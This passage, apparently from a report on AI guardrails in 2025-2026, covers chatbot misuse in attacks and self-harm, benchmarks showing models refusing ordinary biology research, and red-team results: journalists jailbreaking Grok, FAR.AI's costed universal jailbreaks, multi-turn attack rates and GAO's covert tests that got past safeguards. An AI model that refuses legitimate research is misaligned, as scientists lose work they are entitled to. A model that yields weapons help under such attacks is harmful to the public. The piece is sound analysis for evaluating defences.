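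Accuracy matters here because it was missing from the Grok 3 episode, but it isn't the same as uplift, which means making someone more able to do harm. Nobody has reported what these users did next, or what they could have found with a search. They presumably included novelists, worried parents and people testing the limits, and a ban treats them all alike. Anyone serious about doing harm lost ChatGPT's help but could still use something else.

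A mass shooting in Canada shows how little banning a user can achieve. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025, after its systems flagged possible violence, but had not told the police. Eight people died in the attack in Tumbler Ridge the following February. The monitoring identified the right person, and there is no public evidence that the chatbot gave the suspect any skill they lacked, so the more important failure was probably that OpenAI did not alert the police.

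OpenAI has since changed its practice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company said it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but gave no breakdown. OpenAI also said it would give less detail about past mass attacks even where other websites supply it, so it evidently no longer treats public availability as a sufficient reason to answer.

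What a chatbot contributed to other attacks is just as hard to establish:

- **New Delhi, November 2025.** McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort. Research of that kind is possible without a chatbot, and its effect on the bomb is unknown.
- **Florida and Pirkkala, Finland.** Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* lists attacks in both places as ones whose perpetrators may have used AI to plan. Pearl, citing a report on the Florida shooting, describes most of the alleged help to attackers so far as general advice and encouragement.
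- **An alleged poisoning in the United States.** A man is suing OpenAI because, he says, ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. InternetUA's *ChatGPT опинився в центрі скандалу через звинувачення у допомозі з отруєнням* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the criminal case for lack of evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave the police information.

The headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls this the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting, although the man survived. Two other counts are more careful. In *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, reports at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 cases worldwide, linked to more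 than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without AI. Neither count includes staged tests, such as the one Meyer (2026) describes in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*.

Analysts read this record differently. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive, so even partial help is dangerous. The cases so far fit the CSIS view better. In none of them did a chatbot enable a novice to make a biological weapon, but a few dozen cases can't rule out a rare event. They also can't show whether guardrails, the difficulty of the work or a shortage of people who want to do it explains the absence of such a case.

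Most documented misuse involves ordinary violence, where the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreaks suggest that guardrails have been weaker than they are for biology. Companies have good reason to guard biological information most closely, since a single successful biological attack could kill far more people. But the absence of such attacks is not evidence that the same companies protect people well against bombs, shootings and poison.

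### Self-harm

Uplift, as usually defined, is the wrong measure for self-harm. A person in crisis needs no laboratory or special skill, and the relevant information is seldom hard to find, so a chatbot's answer may add almost no uplift. It can still do serious damage because it reaches the person at a moment when the response matters. LBC also reported that Grok gave out detailed information on suicide methods.

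A chatbot compares poorly with a search engine here. The major search engines place a helpline above the results for many such queries. A chatbot that simply answers removes that interruption, and it can also agree with the person's despair over a long conversation, which a list of links can't do. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar point about people drifting towards violence, for whom small encouragements add up even when no single answer teaches them anything.

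Delay also helps more with suicide than with weapons. Someone refused help with a weapon can come back tomorrow with the same plan, but many suicidal crises pass, and a person who stops for an hour may no longer want to attempt suicide. But people in distress also need a reply that takes them seriously and helps them reach another person. A bare refusal withholds the information without giving them that support, and a test that counts only refusals would still score it as a success.

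## 2025 and 2026: What guardrails cost the people they block

In xAI's self-harm test for Grok 4.6, a reply that refuses to help a person in distress fails if it doesn't direct them to support. xAI reports that the model failed 0.84% of the time. Refusals can also hurt people who ask about a disease, a toxin or a software flaw for good reasons. The third futility claim is that guardrails do more harm than they prevent. Guardrails now need little extra computing, since Anthropic's latest classifiers probably add less than 1%. Most of the dispute is about refused requests, lost privacy and the power of the companies that set the rules.

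### Claude and the hantavirus outbreak

Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. This was presumably the outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which health authorities were dealing with in May 2026. The Next Web's account doesn't include what the researchers asked, how long the block lasted or how Anthropic responded.

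Those details would determine how serious the case was. A researcher who got the answer from another chatbot a minute later lost very little, while one whose analysis stalled for a day may have delayed other people's decisions. Any delay would be hard to trace to Claude, because the agency had other problems. Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, reported wide criticism of its response.

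The same filters also blocked ordinary users. In May, a user called pell wrote in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that they had asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The software paused the chat and offered to continue with an older model. According to its notice, the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats".

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to frustrate some users. The August revision of the biology classifier was meant to let through everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or how a disease causes its symptoms, but it did less for professionals. When it announced free subscriptions for scientists, Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development, and that biologists and chemists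 would have to use its Opus models. A CDC virologist would still face these limits.

### How often models refuse ordinary biology

Several groups measured over-refusal in biology in 2026. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, asking for similar work on a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or organism under especially strict controls. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero to about 95%.

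Models that refused more requests were not necessarily better at spotting danger. Nine models reliably refused a separate set of plainly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, according to the leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Grok 4.20 was also the best at separating the harmless proteins from the most dangerous ones, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse at separating them than earlier versions and caught no more of the dangerous requests.

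That ranking assumes a model should refuse the requests about the most dangerous proteins. Weidener and colleagues framed those requests as legitimate research, so a vaccine laboratory might count the refusals as mistakes.

Refusals disrupt more work when a model runs a series of tasks by itself, because one refusal can stop all the later tasks. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of projects would stop before they were finished.

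### Grok 4.6's two numbers

On 1 September 2026, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported Grok 4.6's results on a harder test, described in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). The test has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 red-team tasks that look like ordinary research but hide a hazard, usually in the attached data. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, leaving about a third of the legitimate work undone.

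Both numbers are needed because a model could get a perfect score on one by refusing everything, or on the other by refusing nothing. Refusing by coin flip would score about 50% on each, so a total above 100% is a rough sign that a model does better than chance. Grok 4.6's two scores add up to 124%.

Most earlier models did worse than a coin flip. In July, Wintermute and colleagues reported on 16 combinations of a model and the software that ran it. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks in both sets. At least one of them caught slightly more hidden hazards than Grok 4.6 later did, but the Opus models refused far more ordinary research.

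The probable cause is vocabulary, since the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and the red-team tasks avoid them. Most refusals came from the company's filter before the model had looked at any data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. But LatchBio, a biology software company that helped build the test, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the files. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model it guards.

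The test is deliberately difficult for keyword filters, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Its designers also had a stake in the subject. One of them, Patrick Boyle, said in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that using frontier AI for bioengineering was a daily experience "of frustration".

xAI reports that no other model in the September comparison scored above 50% on both measures. With so few tasks, that lead is uncertain. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 45% to 72% for the red-team score and from about 52% to 76% for the routine one. The result also comes from an updated version of Grok 4.6, which did much better than the versions LatchBio had tested before, so it does not describe the model as xAI first released it.

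### Which refusals are mistakes

xAI wrote in September that it considers over-refusal as serious a risk as helping someone do harm. Yet in the Grok 4.6 model card, xAI presents it as progress that the model refused 90.7% of the most severe requests in an internal biology test, up from 83.3%, and describes those requests as non-malicious. The two positions can fit together, because an answer may be dangerous to give out whatever the motive of the person asking. But an honest person who sent one of those requests would call the refusal a mistake.

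SecureBio's test deals with this by sorting questions into three groups. SecureBio wants models to refuse the first group for everyone, answer the second only for verified researchers, and always answer the third. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on the test, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the first two groups combined, refusing 96.4% of the questions. It answered only 76.3% of the third group, refusing about 34 of the 144 questions, most of them close to the boundary.

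Security work has the same ambiguity. On xAI's hacking test, Grok 4.6 helped with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.6 Sol refused a benign request. xAI counts the help as an error, but someone hired to attack a client's network with permission might choose GPT-5.6 Sol because of it. Over-refusal also appeared in an xAI test of everyday AI engineering that wasn't designed to measure it, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2 of 29 tasks.

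### Who can get the limits lifted

The companies' main remedy is verified access, in which they lift some limits for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. A vetted group should contain very few malicious users, so they can refuse fewer of its requests with little added risk.

OpenAI runs two such schemes for biology. In the first, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations supply details about themselves and their intended uses. The second, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, gives selected institutions a less restricted service if they have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI admits in the second document that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

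Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic restored it only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved, Newsday reported. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic is also setting up a programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. For a separate rare-disease grant scheme, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might get exemptions. Its free subscriptions for scientists are easier to get, since anyone who leads an academic or nonprofit laboratory can apply and add their team. However, these subscriptions don't remove the limits on Fable.

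These rules favour large institutions, especially American ones. An independent researcher fits neither of OpenAI's schemes. An academic complained on OpenAI's user forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that useful scientific tools should not belong to selected organisations while other universities receive blanket refusals, and gave scientists in Brazil as an example. This is a weakness for disease control, because many outbreaks begin far from the institutions that are easiest for an American company to check. Vetting also takes time, so an agency needs access before an outbreak starts.

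Vetting can also let the wrong person in. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic listed this among attempts at work that could have led to biological weapons. But scientists have done similar research openly, and a grant application normally goes to reviewers. If the applicant was a working scientist, a vetting scheme might well have accepted them. In that case, Anthropic either blocked legitimate research or stopped a qualified person from doing something dangerous, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

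### Private conversations and public knowledge

Monitoring allows a company to refuse less, because it can look for suspicious patterns instead of blocking every doubtful question, but users lose some privacy. Anthropic's September report on misuse included snippets of prompts the company had found, as Ortutay notes. Some of the ChatGPT conversations about poison reached biology and terrorism experts, according to The Next Web. Few people will sympathize with someone who plans a poisoning, but a novelist who asked similar questions presumably didn't expect other people to read them either.

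Large customers can press for better terms. Axios reported that Anthropic introduced new privacy safeguards for business users in September. An individual can do little except choose another chatbot. A company could reduce the intrusion by deleting conversations that its software has cleared and publishing the number that its staff read. A classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it can work without storing the conversation.

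One objection is that guardrails give a few companies the power to decide what scientists may ask. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a model that refuses their routine tasks is stricter than the academic journals that published the methods. The rules also look mechanical, so a biologist may have no way to argue for an exception. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign of fixed templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. Governments can impose even blunter rules. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, regardless of purpose.

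For now, competition limits this power. The models differ so much that a scientist refused by one company can usually turn to another, as can someone planning a poisoning. If every company adopted the same limits, guardrails would stop more misuse, but honest users who were refused would have nowhere else to go.

### Five thousand honest users

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 10 of them malicious, and its filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest ones, or about 5,000. Because malicious conversations are so rare, 99.8% of the conversations it blocks are honest even if it catches all 10. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.05%, roughly the share of all traffic that Anthropic's latest classifiers refused, it would still block about 500 honest conversations.

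Low error rates are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biology filter that refused none of 288 legitimate research plans. Even if those plans were a random sample, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as 1%. Testers would need about 600 plans with no wrong refusals to show that the rate was below 0.5%.

Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

malicious users stopped × harm each would have done > honest users stopped × cost of each wrong block

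If a guardrail blocks 5,000 honest users for every 10 malicious ones, it is justified only if the expected harm from each malicious conversation is at least 500 times the harm from each wrong block. A quick appeal lowers that threshold because honest users recover some of what they lose. The harm figures below are invented.

| Cost of a wrong block | Harm needed per malicious conversation, no appeal | Harm needed if appeals recover 80% of the cost |
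|---|---|---|
| $2 (the user rephrases the question) | $1,000 | $200 |
| $20 (the user loses half an hour) | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 (a team loses a day) | $1 million | $200,000 |

The expected harm of a conversation is the chance that it leads to damage multiplied by the size of the damage, counting only the uplift the chatbot provides. A conversation with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion pandemic has an expected harm of $1 million, which justifies the filter in every row. If someone planning a $50,000 fraud has a 90% chance of finding equally good help elsewhere, the expected harm is $5,000. That justifies the filter only if a wrong block costs less than $10, or less than $50 with the appeal.

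Malicious users can appeal as well, so the reviewer has to be better than the filter at telling them apart from honest ones. The reviewer also has to be fast, because an appeal that takes a week is no use during an outbreak.

An average doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If 10,000 of the million conversations were professional biology and all the wrong blocks fell on them, biologists would be refused half the time, while everyone else would see no problem with the filter.

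### Fewer limits or more

In *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an anonymous biologist argues that every technology can be used for good or harm, so Anthropic must show that AI in biology is unusually harmful relative to its benefits. The laboratory trial, in which access to mid-2025 models did not clearly help novices, gives this argument some support. People also die when a vaccine is delayed, but research that didn't happen is less visible than a screenshot of a dangerous chatbot answer. A determined attacker can switch to an open-weight model, while a hospital or government agency may allow its staff to use only approved software. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers.

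The strongest argument for more limits is that a successful biological attack could kill very large numbers of people, while most wrong blocks waste time, which a company can partly make up for. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient and that the field needed near perfection, Fortune (2025) reported. The danger also grows with the benefits. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that malicious people could misuse the same capabilities that make AI promising for scientists.

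Heidecke's standard can't be met for both kinds of error at once. How much that matters depends on the subject. Few honest people need step-by-step help with a nerve agent, so a strict limit there hinders few of them and might prevent a great deal of harm. Many more need help with viruses and toxins, and a filter that reacts to those words seriously hinders them while missing hazards that someone has deliberately hidden. The third futility claim is persuasive against such broad filters but much weaker against narrow limits on weapons.

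## 2026: Outside testers put a price on breaking each chatbot, and governments respond

By January 2026 Grok had a guardrail against weapons requests, but journalists from the British radio station LBC got round it in less than five minutes. Grok identified some of the information they wanted as restricted and tried to steer them towards safer subjects, but they still obtained instructions for several chemical agents and information about a biological one.

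LBC tried to get the same answers from other popular chatbots, but their safeguards blocked the attempts. LBC didn't name them, so the comparison is rough. Still, its journalists were presumably not expert jailbreakers, and they could tell weak guardrails from strong ones in an afternoon.

The British government said the findings suggested that xAI was "yet again" failing to act responsibly, and that this "cannot go unchecked". It raised the matter with the company and said it expected immediate action. LBC had asked X and xAI for comment before publication and received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

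The government was probably thinking of the scandal over Grok's images. In the preceding weeks, users had publicly asked the chatbot for sexually explicit deepfakes of women and, allegedly, for sexual images of children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer told the House of Commons that X was working to comply fully with British law. The images did harm as soon as they appeared on X, where anyone could see them. A chatbot gives weapons instructions to one person in private, so a regulator is much less likely to hear of them unless a journalist looks for them.

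### Fifteen models under repeated questioning

xAI's own tests of Grok 4.1 had stopped after one message. On 27 May, Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, published a study of what happens when an attacker keeps going. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 hosted models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, and across all the models they made another 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could carry on after a refusal.

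| | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look equally strong on single prompts, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude. Persistence didn't always help the attacker, as the failure rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations than on single prompts. A company therefore can't work out one rate from the other.

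Grok 4.1 Fast can be run with or without reasoning before it answers. Without reasoning, its rate rose by more than 54 points in conversation. Turning reasoning on cut the conversation rate by about 45 points. A software firm that chose the faster, non-reasoning setting for its product would have had a much weaker guardrail, and its customers would have had no way to know.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product adds, so these rates probably overstate what ordinary users could obtain. The single-prompt failures were also concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would help with a nerve agent.

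### Fable 5: jailbroken, withdrawn and restored

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its classifiers diverted sensitive cybersecurity and biology questions to a weaker model. Pliny the Liberator soon posted screenshots and claimed to have "liberated" the model on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic denied that Pliny's posts showed a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers work separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals doesn't switch them off. Anthropic also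 reviewed recent use of Fable 5 more widely and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the classifiers.

This defence is plausible, but only Anthropic could check most of it. It has the logs that show which model wrote each answer, and it decided what counted as dangerous. It also used a narrower definition of a jailbreak than most people do. Talking a model out of its refusal defeats one of Anthropic's layers of protection, even if the more important one still works.

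On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check who its users were, so it suspended both models for everyone.

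The Trump administration feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models. The order may have concerned a separate incident from Pliny's posts, because the posts covered several subjects, while the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed involved minor software flaws.

Security specialists objected to the order. According to a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considered a restriction on all foreigners "highly questionable". The newsletter also quotes an open letter in which a group led by Alex Stamos complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders use such models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and the order deprived them of that help for more than two weeks.

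The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, apparently in exchange for calmer relations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to develop a common scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic published an early draft of that system and a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block.

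A scoring system is badly needed. If people jailbreak every frontier model within days, a government that withdraws any jailbroken model will end up withdrawing all of them. The list should also help with the next dispute, since outsiders can compare a screenshot with a standard that Anthropic wrote beforehand.

### Grok 4.5 and the figure of 0.73%

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as more a tool for programming and office work than a chatbot for the public. Within hours, Pliny claimed to have bypassed its guardrails and published screenshots of prohibited material, according to Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*. Some people called this a hack, but Penligent points out that there was no evidence that anyone had broken into the company's servers or stolen the model.

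xAI published the model's card on 14 July under its newer trade name. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 0.73% for requests that the model should refuse, measured under "intense adversarial pressure". Unlike the tests of Grok 4.1, this one included attacks that ran over several messages. With all its safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries in other tests. xAI also called its safeguards "non-intrusive" and promised never to hand a user silently to a weaker model, which reads like a dig at Fable 5.

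Pliny's screenshots are consistent with the 0.73% average, because a few attacks can work even when the average is that low. FAR.AI set out to measure how many such attacks exist and how hard they are to find, which the screenshots can't show.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, and had tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They built 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

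They tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, explosives, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed for feasibility and danger. The rest were less technical and openly malicious.

To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one area. Trying every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least four went on to a second round of 24 requests, and those that worked on half of the 24 were tried on all 72.

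FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
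| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area, so someone with similar experience would hardly need to search for one.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result for Grok by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from the model in every area tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The cheapest area was cyberattacks, at $24. In biology, the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on Grok 4.3. xAI seems to have strengthened the model's safeguards in biology, where a failure could kill the most people, but the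 model did no better than its predecessor in the other four areas.

Even that improvement is uncertain, because FAR.AI used AI graders that missed many successful answers. When its staff checked 600 of the graders' decisions, they found that the graders rarely mistook a failure for a success (2.3%) but missed 23.6% of the successes, and about a third in biology. If the graders missed a third of the answers to a biological jailbreak that worked every time, it would score about 67%, which is below the threshold. The ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold, so the graders don't always miss that many. But the zero for Grok 4.5 may partly reflect strict grading, and the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than those in the table.

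xAI's 0.73% and FAR.AI's 63 universal jailbreaks look irreconcilable, but they are closer than they seem. Suppose that 63 of 1,000 attacks each work on three quarters of the requests in just one of the five areas, and that the other 937 never work. The average success rate is then 63/1,000 × 3/4 × 1/5, or about 0.9%. A company could therefore report a figure close to xAI's for a model with dozens of reusable jailbreaks. The tests used different requests and attacks, so this doesn't show that xAI's number was right, only that a low average is poor evidence that reusable jailbreaks are rare.

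The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out a successful attack. Even if up to about 0.3% of all such attacks worked, 1,000 chosen at random could plausibly all fail. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. FAR.AI therefore gives a minimum price for breaking these two models and doesn't call them unbreakable.

The biology classifier behind Fable 5's result also blocked some honest users' requests, because Anthropic had not yet relaxed it. FAR.AI did not count over-refusal in the ranking.

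FAR.AI acknowledges other limits of its test. Every attack was fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the model's replies. This excluded adaptive methods, such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique, which cost more to run. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The testers also didn't check whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone. Some of the specialists thought that certain chemistry and explosives requests could have innocent uses.

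Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to reading the results as "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. FAR.AI's count does give equal weight to a jailbreak that yields crude malware and one that yields help with a nerve agent. But the threshold of 54 requests already excludes attacks that got a single answer by luck, and severity can't explain why the same attacks produced 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for two of its competitors.

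Timm and colleagues think practice is the explanation, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent about a year or more improving their layered safeguards. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses that FAR.AI found when it attacked ChatGPT agent. Either way, the leading companies use defences that they have described publicly and competitors could copy.

These prices apply to models from July, and xAI has since released Grok 4.6 and 4.7. FAR.AI plans to update its ranking with each major release. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* suggests that Grok has improved. It ranks Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.61. F5, which sells security products, uses its own attacks and scoring, so nobody can tell from that score what it would now cost to jailbreak Grok.

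### How Fable 5 could fail in June and pass in July

Reports of a Fable 5 jailbreak appeared within days of the model's release, but five weeks later it withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. Both reports can be accurate, because Pliny needed a few striking answers on any sensitive subject, while FAR.AI looked for a single method that worked on most requests about a dangerous subject. Pliny also used more elaborate methods than FAR.AI's fixed attacks, and Anthropic had a month in between to strengthen its safeguards.

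The choice of subjects also matters because companies put their strongest protection around a few areas. Davies noted that a model can therefore look very robust in its published report and then embarrass its maker on social media almost at once. Refusal training may have been the only protection for some of Pliny's subjects, such as psychological manipulation.

The same reasoning is a weaker defense of xAI. Pliny's evidence against Grok 4.5 also consisted only of screenshots, but FAR.AI then found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks for the model in areas that xAI says it guards.

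### Attackers can switch

A guardrail on one chatbot does little to stop someone willing to try others. LBC's journalists could have started with the strictest chatbot and ended with Grok an hour later. Boko Haram's members named six chatbots they had used. FAR.AI concludes that the whole field's safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model within an attacker's reach.

Suppose two of four chatbots each stop 99% of attackers, the other two each stop 20%, and breaking one doesn't change an attacker's chance of breaking another.

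| | Stopped, of 100 attackers who each try one chatbot at random | Stopped, of 100 who each try all four |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 4 |
| The strong pair improve to 99.9% | 60 | 4 |
| The weak pair improve to 90% | about 95 | 79 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar set. Once attackers look for the chatbot that is easiest to break, improving the best guardrails does almost nothing until the worst ones improve. This is a serious argument that a single company's efforts are futile, but also an argument for making the companies with weak guardrails catch up, which would stop most of the attackers in the example.

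The last column overstates the danger from real people, because some give up after one refusal and those who try another chatbot risk being noticed there. But each company sees only what happens on its own service, so a person Anthropic has just banned looks like any other new customer to xAI.

The model with the weakest guardrails also has to be capable enough to be worth switching to. Strong guardrails on Fable 5 still restrict access to any abilities that Grok 4.5 lacks. On one test of attacking known software flaws, the difference was small. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the flaws with its safeguards off, compared with 83.8% for Fable 5's twin, Mythos 5.

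Even if every hosted model had guardrails as strong as the best, attackers could still turn to open-weight models. But during the months in which hosted models stay ahead of open-weight ones, the companies could close the gap between their guardrails.

Attackers may not have to jailbreak a chatbot themselves. In August, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described a subscription chatbot that advertises openly to criminals. Paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month, and the service claims it is not a jailbroken version of someone else's model. Researchers at the security firm ThreatDown concluded that it was reselling access to Grok. The service's code listed Grok as its main engine, and the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4 when they asked what it was.

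Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so that reply would be weak evidence on its own, but it matched the code. The code also listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents. The chatbot's answers did not confirm this, and the researchers couldn't tell how the service had obtained access to Claude, if it had.

Resale spreads the cost of a jailbreak over many customers who couldn't have found one themselves. But the seller has to send all the customers' requests through accounts with xAI, which could cut off every customer at once by closing those accounts, at least until the seller opened new ones. The service may not be very popular. It claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which would be about eight messages each, and nobody has verified either number.

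### The US government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested chatbots the way a patient attacker might use them. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee, had requested the review. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated 16 October and became public in November, when Gliha and Freeman (2026) covered it for Scripps News in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

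In spring 2026, investigators posed as users of the four most popular platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They tried to get a plan for a mass-casualty bombing from two of them and a plan for attacking the electrical grid from the other two. All four provided one in less than 12 hours. The plans named specific targets, and three of them suggested when to strike.

Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing, deleting text or suspending an account. The investigators got past them every time with common techniques. GAO assigned the platforms to the scenarios at random and labelled them A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan, or whether Grok's safeguards failed sooner than the others'.

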